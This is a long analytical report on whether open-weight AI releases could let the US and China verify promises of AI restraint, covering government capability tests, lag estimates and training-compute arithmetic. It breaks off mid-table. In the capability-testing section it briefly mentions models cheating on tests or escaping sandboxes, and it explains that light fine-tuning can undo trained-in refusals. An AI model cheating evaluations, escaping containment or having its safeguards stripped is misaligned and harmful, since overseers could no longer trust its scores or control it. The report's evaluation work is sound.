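# Open-weight AI releases as evidence of national restraint

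## Open weights, promises of restraint, and the argument that links them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Several leading AI companies in China and a few in the United States publish such models. A rival government can download them and test them in its own laboratories.

The United States and China each have reasons to fear what the other may build. Either might promise some limit on its own AI development if it could tell whether the other was keeping a matching promise. Some argue that published weights help because they are easy to test, so each country can see how advanced the other is. Critics reply that a country can withhold its most important models, in which case the published ones reveal little about whether it is holding back.

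### What a developer publishes and what it keeps

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, although running a model of that size takes a server with many specialised chips. Anyone who has the file can ask the model anything without the developer knowing, and can train it further for their own purposes. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper note in The Wire China (2026) that researchers have found ways to improve open-weight models, and to adapt them for biological or cyber harm, with limited computing resources.

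The download usually comes with a licence, code for running the model and often a technical report. It usually lacks the training data and training code, and it almost never includes a record of failed experiments, so the downloader can run the model but cannot recreate it from what was released. Officials and companies often call such models "open-source", but in software that term implies publishing what a stranger would need to rebuild the product, which open-weight releases rarely do.

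A closed model is available only through its developer's service. Users send requests and get answers, but the weights stay on the developer's machines, and the developer can refuse a customer or withdraw the model. An internal model is kept within a company or state body and is not available to the public in any form. Every model starts out internal, and some are never released.

As of late 2026, the main Chinese publishers of open weights are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). These firms usually publish their models' weights, though Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed. American companies mostly keep their weights private, including those of their strongest models. However, OpenAI has published a smaller model family called gpt-oss, Google publishes the Gemma models, and Meta became known in the field for its open-weight Llama series.

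The US and Chinese governments both favour open models, for different reasons. The US AI Action Plan endorses them as a source of innovation. Loke and Casper write that Chinese policymakers see open weights as a way to speed up industrial upgrading and weaken the effect of American controls on chip exports. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, as an alternative to costly Western systems. Chinese models are also widely downloaded abroad. China blocks Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing models, but according to Loke and Casper, 41 percent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies.

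American analysts can download weights close to the best models Chinese companies offer. Chinese analysts who download gpt-oss get a model well short of the best American ones, and they must study the stronger models through a service the developer controls.

### Four kinds of promise, and what checking them means

A restraint commitment is a state's promise to limit the development or release of AI. Such promises come in four main kinds:

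- A compute cap limits the arithmetic that goes into training a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, a state promises that no company on its territory will spend more than 10^27 FLOP on one model.
- A capability ceiling limits what models can do, whatever their training cost. For example, a state promises that no developer will build a model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help.
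- A pause stops some activity for a time. For example, a state promises that for six months nobody will train a model more capable than the best one now in existence.
- A ban on publishing certain models limits release and leaves development alone. For example, a state promises that no developer will publish the weights of a model that gives untrained people serious help in making a biological weapon.

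Companies build most AI systems, so a state that promises restraint is making a promise about the conduct of firms it may not control well.

Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping its promise, usually by being able to detect violations. It requires an observation that would differ if the other party were cheating. A weighbridge can check a limit on lorry loads, for example, because an overloaded lorry gives a different reading. The difficulty with AI is finding such an observation, and where to look depends on the promise. Outsiders can see a breach of a publication ban because it happens on a public website, but they see little of what happens inside a data centre, where a compute cap would be breached.

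### The argument in four premises

Loke and Casper make the most direct case for open weights as a basis for cooperation. Because the parameters are public, researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model and check whether it complies with a standard. They write that "no blind trust or specialized infrastructure between countries is needed", whereas closed models would require one or the other. They propose a technical working group of American and Chinese experts, which could lead to shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and later to red lines for closed ones.

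Their claim about checking concerns the models themselves. If the two countries agreed that no open-weight model should do a certain thing, each could download the other's models and look. The argument about national restraint is more ambitious, since it moves from the published model to the country behind it. It needs four premises:

1. A released model shows what its developer can build.
2. A country's best released model is close to its best model.
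3. Knowing that level lets a rival check a commitment.
4. Being able to check makes both sides readier to hold back.

The first premise is the best supported. If a downloaded model solves a hard problem that its developer cannot have planted in the training data, the ability is real, and the developer either produced it or obtained it from somebody else. Governments already act on this premise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has evaluated DeepSeek's models. Such tests give a lower bound on what a country can do, but checking a promise to hold back requires an upper bound.

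The second premise, that outsiders can infer a country's AI capability from its open-weight releases, holds only if two gaps are small or at least predictable. The first is between the country's open-weight models and its strongest closed ones. Loke and Casper estimate that open models worldwide usually trail the closed frontier by a few months. The second is the internal lead, the gap between the best model the public can use and the best one inside a company or state laboratory.

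A hypothetical example shows how much the inference depends on a laboratory's internal lead. Suppose a state accepts a capability ceiling twelve months of ordinary progress beyond its best open-weight model. Its released closed models are four months ahead of its open ones, and its rival is confident that no laboratory there has an internal model more than five months ahead of those. The state's best model is then at most nine months ahead of the published weights, which is under the ceiling. If the internal lead might be ten months, the total could reach fourteen, and the state could have broken its promise. The published weights are the same in both cases, so the rival needs some other source for its estimate of the internal lead.

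Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of promise. Tests measure capability, so knowing a rival's level bears directly on whether it has kept to a capability ceiling. Compute caps are harder to check this way, because the evaluator would have to estimate the compute used to train a model from what the model can do, and a developer with better methods gets more capability from the same compute. Models published before a pause began can't show whether the pause is being kept.

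The fourth premise is political, and would remain uncertain even if the technical premises were secure. A government that can check its rival's models has less reason to fear being cheated, but it may also discover that the rival is close behind and decide to hurry. Loke and Casper, who are hopeful about cooperation, concede that when trust is low, either side may be tempted to use safety standards as a weapon.

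### The reply: restraint is about what nobody has built

The main objection is that a promise of restraint concerns models a country has chosen not to build, and publishing some models cannot show that it has not built others in a closed laboratory. A state that wanted to cheat would not need to fake anything, because it could let its companies go on publishing ordinary models and keep the forbidden one internal.

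Published weights can expose a state that carelessly breaks a capability ceiling, but they do little to show that a state is keeping one, because a violator would normally avoid publishing models above it. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be keeping a promised ceiling or secretly breaking it. A rival that keeps the ceiling never publishes a model above it, while a rival that breaks it is assumed to have a 10 percent chance of publishing one within a year. If only models below the ceiling appear that year, Bayes' rule raises the government's confidence in the promise from 50 percent to about 53 percent (1 divided by 1.9). A single model above the ceiling would reduce that confidence to zero.

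Defenders of the argument dispute the assumption that violators are careful. Companies publish models to win customers and reputation, and a firm with a much better model gives up a lot by hiding it. In a country with several competing developers, all of them would have to keep quiet. If the pressure to publish is strong, a violator would reveal something in far more than one case in ten, and a year without such a sign would be stronger evidence of restraint. With five cases in ten, the same calculation gives 67 percent. This reply is strongest for commercial models in a crowded market and weakest for a model that a state body builds for its own use, since it has no customers to win. The dispute therefore depends on how large an internal lead can grow and how long a developer or a government would want to keep it hidden.

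### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The question is still hypothetical because the two governments have made no promise of this sort. Their talks on AI took formal shape only in September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the discussion to cover both open-weight and closed-weight models, according to 观察者网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险* (2026), a Chinese account of an Axios report. The Hong Kong business daily 信報財經新聞 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that Bessent said after the meeting that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, with an emergency line for AI safety incidents.

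Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the arrangement at their Washington summit a few days later. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would call for a warning, or how either side should respond to one.

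Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This item comes closest to the problem of internal models, because a model being tested before release is still internal. However, sharing testing methods falls far short of sharing results.

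Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI, and he presented this as separate from the competition between the countries. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more cautious. It spoke of keeping AI under human control but named no specific limits on military systems, as the Czech site Volný points out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers how armed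 forces use AI and does not limit what either country builds.

The next session of the dialogue itself had a separate date, 27 November, which both governments confirmed, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. As of late November, no government statement confirming that the session took place had been found.

No verified US-China limit on AI development is known to exist, and nothing the two governments have announced amounts to a compute cap, a capability ceiling, a pause or a publication ban. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of their content, timing or application. A day earlier, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump had told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.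 He and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

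## What testing a released model shows about a country's capability

The first premise of the argument is that a released model shows what its developer can build. The best evidence for it comes from two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI began publishing tests of Chinese open-weight models in September 2025, and AISI has tested several of the same models. Their results support the premise, but they also show how much examiners can disagree about a model that anyone can download.

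### Why a high score is hard to fake

A weak model cannot score like a strong one on tests its developer has not seen. For example, CAISI built a software test called PortBench and keeps it private. Evaluators give a model a working command-line program, ask it to rewrite the program in another programming language, and run hidden checks on the result. A model cannot produce a working program by guessing, and a developer that has never seen the tasks cannot have trained its model on the answers. A high score is therefore a lower bound on what the developer can do.

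A low score is weaker evidence, because the evaluator may have run the model badly or the developer may have a better model. For example, in a comparison CAISI published in December 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 42.6 percent of the tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of real software faults. GPT-5, a closed model that OpenAI released the same week, solved 63.0 percent.

Some developers disclose that a released model is less capable than one they have built. In October 2026 Moonshot AI said it had removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a similar version without this change scored 90.5 percent. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures. If they are right, Moonshot had built a better hacking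 model than the one it planned to publish.

High scores can also mislead. When a test is public, its questions and answers may end up in the training data, and the score then partly measures memory. An AI agent may also pass a test by cheating instead of doing the task. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, quoted a researcher who said Kimi K3 lacked the guardrails to stop it "cheating or escaping the sandbox", the sealed environment in which evaluators run the model (Khanna, 2026).

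Test scores for American models can also be misleading. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which a wrongly configured router gave two OpenAI models an easier start than AISI had intended. Evaluators therefore need to read the record of what a model did before treating its score as proof of ability.

A good score also doesn't show where a model's ability came from, because its developer may have trained it on a stronger model's answers.

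### What downloaded weights add

Most of this reasoning would also hold for a closed model that an evaluator tested through its developer's service. Access to the weights makes the evidence better, mainly because the evaluator can test the model without going through the developer.

An evaluator can keep its test questions private by running an open-weight model on its own servers. If it used the developer's service, the developer could use the questions in its next training run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the centre downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and sent nothing to either company's service. This also ensured that the downloaded models produced the answers, whereas a service could pass hard questions to a larger model, or even to another company's.

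The evaluator can also remove refusals. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add outer filters that block them. A model that refuses to write an attack program scores zero on that task even if it could write one. The outer filters no longer apply once someone else runs the weights, and a small amount of extra training can often undo the trained-in refusals. CAISI did not remove the trained-in refusals from GLM-5.2, though the model did not refuse any of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks.

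CAISI measured the full capability of closed American models by testing versions the public cannot get, with the outer safeguards switched off. A Chinese evaluator using the ordinary service would run into those safeguards and would probably underestimate the models' hacking ability.

Further training can bring out abilities that a plain test misses. An evaluator can train the model on a few hundred examples of a task and see how quickly it improves, which helps distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that has it but rarely uses it. Neither government body has published results of this kind for the Chinese models discussed here. AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance, so its figures probably understate their abilities slightly.

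Finally, an evaluator who has the weights can go back to the same model years later with better tests, even if the developer has withdrawn it. Two governments can also run the same file and compare results. This takes expensive equipment. CAISI needed some of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. Evaluators also have to check that their set-up isn't lowering the model's performance, so CAISI first reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had published.

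### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI estimates how far one country is behind another by using test scores to give each model a single ability score, then comparing release dates. The test scores alone do not show the size of the lag.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to this list before it had any scores, so it could not drop a test because of an unwelcome result. Two of the tests were held out, meaning their questions were not public. These were PortBench and a set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test. A few outside parties may have seen the puzzles. CAISI ran the models with the same software and the same limits on how much text they could read and write, because a model allowed to work longer usually solves more problems.

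It then combines the results using Item Response Theory, a method that psychologists developed for school and aptitude exams. A student who gets ten hard questions right is better than one who gets ten easy questions right, and the method takes account of this by estimating the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and test tasks as the questions. The formula is:

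p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ (sigma), defined as σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, x is zero and the model has a 50 percent chance. The chance rises towards 100 percent as ability climbs above difficulty and falls towards zero as ability drops below it.

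A computer finds the θ and δ values that make the formula best match the actual successes and failures. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the tests within each domain equally. Otherwise a hacking test with 285 challenges would far outweigh a mathematics test with 30 problems.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so a given difference in ability scores produces the same odds ratio on an easy task as on a hard one.

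CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 extra points multiply the odds of solving a given task by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times the odds (3^(460/200)). In its later reports, CAISI describes the scale as a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which gives about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)).

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 12 to 14 times V4 Pro's, but this does not mean that it solves 12 to 14 times as many tasks. Using the higher figure, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. On tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 60 percent of the time. On tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 is close to 100 percent, so the two look almost the same.

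The last step is to measure the lag. CAISI plots each country's frontier models by release date and ability score, and fits a straight line to each country's points. A model counts as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago the United States reached China's current level. For V4 Pro, the nearest American match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

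The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, and the DeepSeek results cast doubt on that assumption. V4 Pro solved 46 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a puzzle were more than four times as high. On FrontierScience, a test of expert scientific reasoning, the scores were 74 and 79 percent, and the odds differed by a factor of only 1.3. Neither ratio is close to 12, partly because each test mixes tasks that both models do easily with tasks that neither can do, which brings their average scores closer together. But the results also suggest that V4 Pro was much closer to GPT-5.5 in some fields than in others, which an overall score doesn't show.

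### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months behind or two

In its technical report, DeepSeek used tests it had selected and found V4 Pro about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI, however, scored Opus 4.6 at 999, about 200 points above V4 Pro.

The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests:

| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
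|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No, with limited exposure | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 32%, partly estimated |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 96% |

The two software tests are the most informative pair. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and by 34 points on the private one, PortBench. DeepSeek's model may have seen a good deal of material resembling the public test, but the gap could also be wider on PortBench because that test is better at separating the strongest models from the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, also dropped from 73 percent on SWE-Bench Verified to 41 percent on PortBench.

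The choice of tests mattered far more than statistical error. Using CAISI's tests instead of DeepSeek's changed V4 Pro's estimated lag behind the American frontier by six months. CAISI gives the model's score a margin of error of 28 points in either direction, which equals about half a month of progress at the frontier. The frontier rose from roughly 800 points to 1260 between August 2025 and April 2026, or nearly 60 points a month.

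The pattern recurred with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Z.ai ranked the model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers publish the results that suit them, so a government that wants to know how capable a rival is needs to run its own tests.

### Kimi K3: a useful test before the weights were public

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study of how well the model could hack.

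One part used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious stage is a full exploit, which lets the attacker run any code on the target machine. K3 achieved no full exploits in the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models averaged 20.

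The other part, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps are harder because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. K3's average therefore put it less than halfway to the capability of a model that finishes. It did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. The simulation had no defenders, so even a complete run shows only that a model can attack a small and poorly protected network.

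One full run is enough to prove that a model can do a task, so a government worried about what a rival's model could do at its best should look at the best attempt as well as the average.

Before anybody outside could download the weights, the institutes had established a lower bound on what Moonshot could build, so published weights are not strictly necessary for establishing one. The same approach would work for a closed Chinese model if its developer let foreign evaluators use it.

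But the institutes tested K3 before its weights were out, and they write that the way it was hosted limited which tests they could run. Their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than those for the other models. AISI had already said it would test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were out. Testing through a hosted service also depends on the developer's cooperation, which is likely to be lowest when two governments suspect each other of cheating.

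### Why estimates of the lag differ

Published estimates of how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the American frontier range from about two to nine months. Most can be right at the same time because they measure different things.

| Source | Model | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's figures, as CAISI reads them | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
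| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | About 6, from release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4, from release dates |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |

The measured lag varies widely with the type of task, even within one field. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months combines two results for GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks that each test a specific hacking skill, the model matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On long simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. Long attacks require planning over many hours, and AISI cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill or loses track of its plan. AISI treats the longer lag as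 weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

A country's measured lag can shrink because the tests changed. CAISI's estimate of China's overall lag fell from about eight months for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2. This suggests that China was catching up, but part of the improvement may come from the July assessment leaving out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas. AISI has better evidence that the gap narrowed, at least in hacking, because its tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

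The field tested also affects the answer, though not in a consistent direction. The Decoder suggests that K3 did poorly at hacking because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests. That explanation fits GLM-5.2 less easily, because its lag was shorter in hacking than overall.

Estimates also compare different groups. AISI measures open-weight models against closed ones, while CAISI measures China against the United States. The results are similar now because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. They would diverge if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, because that model would shorten China's lag but not the lag of open models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 lags Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and a Mozilla estimate of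 three to six months.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the date of the comparison. K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index shortly after its release in July, and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because other companies had released new models. The gap will usually look smaller on the day of a Chinese release than just after an American one. In December, Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardened test network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had ranked just above K3 in July, failed every time, so July's comparison with American models is out of date.

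Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which can make it seem tiny. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis from October 2026 of a public test called LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the leading Anthropic model 83.4. A 3 percent gap can be consistent with a six-month lag, because on tests where every strong model does well, scores bunch near the top and months of progress may add only a point or two.

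When the frontier jumps, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable than the best one. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of its largest increases in hacking ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and from GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 arrived two months later, at roughly the level Opus 4.6 had reached in February. That is a lag of four months, but in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench against 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. A government checking a capability ceiling should therefore care more about what the rival's model can do than how many months behind it is. The lag is more useful for guessing when the rival might reach the ceiling.

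### When a rival marks the exam

Chinese officials have reason to distrust these figures. An American agency chose the tests, keeps the questions on its most informative test secret, and answers to a government that wants to lead in AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the first results in September 2025, included a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". The agency might be tempted to make a rival look weak, or to make it look alarmingly strong when seeking funding.

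Publishing the questions would not solve the problem, because developers could then train on them and the test would no longer be useful.

Open weights reduce the scope for abuse. If CAISI misreported a score on a public test, a laboratory in China or anywhere else could run the same weights and show the mistake. Outsiders can also challenge the test set-up, which can change the result. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics tests, and says that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without them. If a hostile examiner had left the instructions out, Z.ai could have demonstrated the effect. Outsiders would find it much harder to prove such a mistake with a closed model, because the developer could have altered it since the test.

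On its own set of hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which matches CAISI's result. The agreement is reassuring, although the two bodies work closely together and their governments are allies, so Beijing would find a neutral country's laboratory more convincing. An evaluator could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its questions before the test and the questions afterwards, so that anyone could confirm it had not changed them. Each set of questions could then be used only once.

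The objection matters less if the purpose is to check a promise. A government that wants to know whether its rival has broken a capability ceiling mainly needs to convince itself, and it can trust its own secret test. Disclosure becomes important when it wants to accuse the rival in public or persuade other countries to act, because an accusation based on secret questions would be easy to dismiss.

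The American examiner, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is publishing very little and has no permanent director. It has stopped publishing its research, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Khanna's letter cites press reports that the centre was blocked from publishing assessments. No US government test of a Chinese model since the K3 study had come to light by early December 2026.

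Such tests are still in demand. In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. AISI is still publishing, and had committed to further tests of leading open-weight models. The American centre may also be testing Chinese models without announcing it, which would still inform Washington about China's capability. But Beijing would not know what Washington had concluded, and outsiders could not check the work.

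## What published weights show about training compute and origin

A compute cap limits the total arithmetic used to train a model, and published weights don't record that total. The usual estimate requires the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. An evaluator can get the size from the files but has to rely on the developer's claim about the amount of text. The weights can therefore make a very large breach of a cap look unlikely, but they cannot prove that the developer stayed under it. They also cannot show how much of the model's ability came from someone else's model.

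### What the files contain

A release normally includes a short configuration file that lists the number of layers in the model, their width and the number format. Software reads this file to run the weights, so a developer who falsified it would publish a model that didn't work. Anyone can also count the weights directly.

Most large open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer holds many small networks, the experts, and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. Training compute depends on the active parameters, which are the ones that work on a given token.

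Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gave the model's total of 2.8 trillion parameters but not the number active for each token. The description Moonshot published with the weights gives 104 billion active parameters, so an estimate of training compute based on the total would have been about 27 times too high. Outsiders no longer depend on Moonshot for such details. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the engineering newsletter codepointer, used the configuration file to identify the 24 of K3's 93 layers that use conventional attention, a more compute-intensive way of relating each token to earlier ones. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) added K3 to its survey of model designs after the configuration became public.

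K3's weights are in a 4-bit format, but this doesn't show how precise the arithmetic was earlier in training or which chips did it. Moonshot adopted the format only in the later stages of training, and chose it so that the model would run on many kinds of hardware.

The files also leave out the training tokens, the number of chips, the failed runs and the amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot released much of its software and described how it collected its data, but did not release the data, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes.

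### Estimating the compute behind DeepSeek-V3

The usual estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × T

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. When the model reads a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

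DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). The estimate is therefore:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If two governments had agreed on a cap of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would appear to comply. But if DeepSeek had used three times as many tokens as it reported, or 44.4 trillion, the compute would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice the cap. The published files would have the same size and structure in both cases.

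Chip records provide a second way to check this number. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by that time gives about 330 trillion operations per second per chip. Both the H800 and the H100 peak at about 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, and roughly double that in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the training. The chips would have run at about a sixth of their 8-bit peak, which is believable. If DeepSeek had trained on three times as many tokens in the same hours, they would have run at about half of that peak, which would be remarkable for a run on thousands of chips. A developer that understated its tokens threefold would therefore probably have to understate its chip-hours too. Both figures come from the developer, so this check is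 better at catching carelessness than dishonesty.

Chip figures can give an upper bound on training compute, because a chip can't exceed its peak speed. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model, gives a budget of 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. At a peak of roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second per chip in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could have done at most about 7 × 10^24 operations. The bound is reliable only if someone can confirm the number of chips and days, which can't be done from the downloaded weights.

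The size of the model provides a looser bound. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded the limit only if its developer had trained it on about 4,500 trillion tokens, 300 times the reported number. Huang Zhenxin, an executive at Moonshot, has said that the world's usable training data is close to running out, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. A developer could repeat data or generate more, but a hidden run 300 times larger than the declared one is hard to believe. Published weights are useful evidence when the cap is far above the estimated training compute, but of little use when the two are within about a factor of three.

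### What the $5.576 million left out

DeepSeek estimated a cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) states that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, but many readers took it as the cost of developing the model. A rental price also leaves out salaries and the full cost of buying chips. Some comparisons put the figure against roughly $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is fair only if both numbers cover the same items.

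Failed runs and trial models leave no reliable trace in published weights. This matters for a compute cap because its drafters have to decide whether experiments count. If the cap applies only to the final run, a developer can use a lot of compute on experiments that make that run more efficient. If it applies to experiments too, the published weights provide almost no evidence of compliance.

Company accounts can help here. Epoch AI has compared what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported spending on compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their models. It matched each period of spending with models released a quarter later, because developers spend the money months before a release. This works only for companies that publish accounts.

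### What the files leave unknown about Kimi K3

K3's active parameter count is public, so the estimate of its training compute depends on the number of training tokens. Moonshot's announcement gives no token count, chip count or compute total. K3's predecessor provides one starting point. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for that model, which implies about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The table estimates K3's compute for different token counts.

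| Assumed training tokens | Reason for the assumption | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Same as Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 20 trillion | Huang's example, explained below | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
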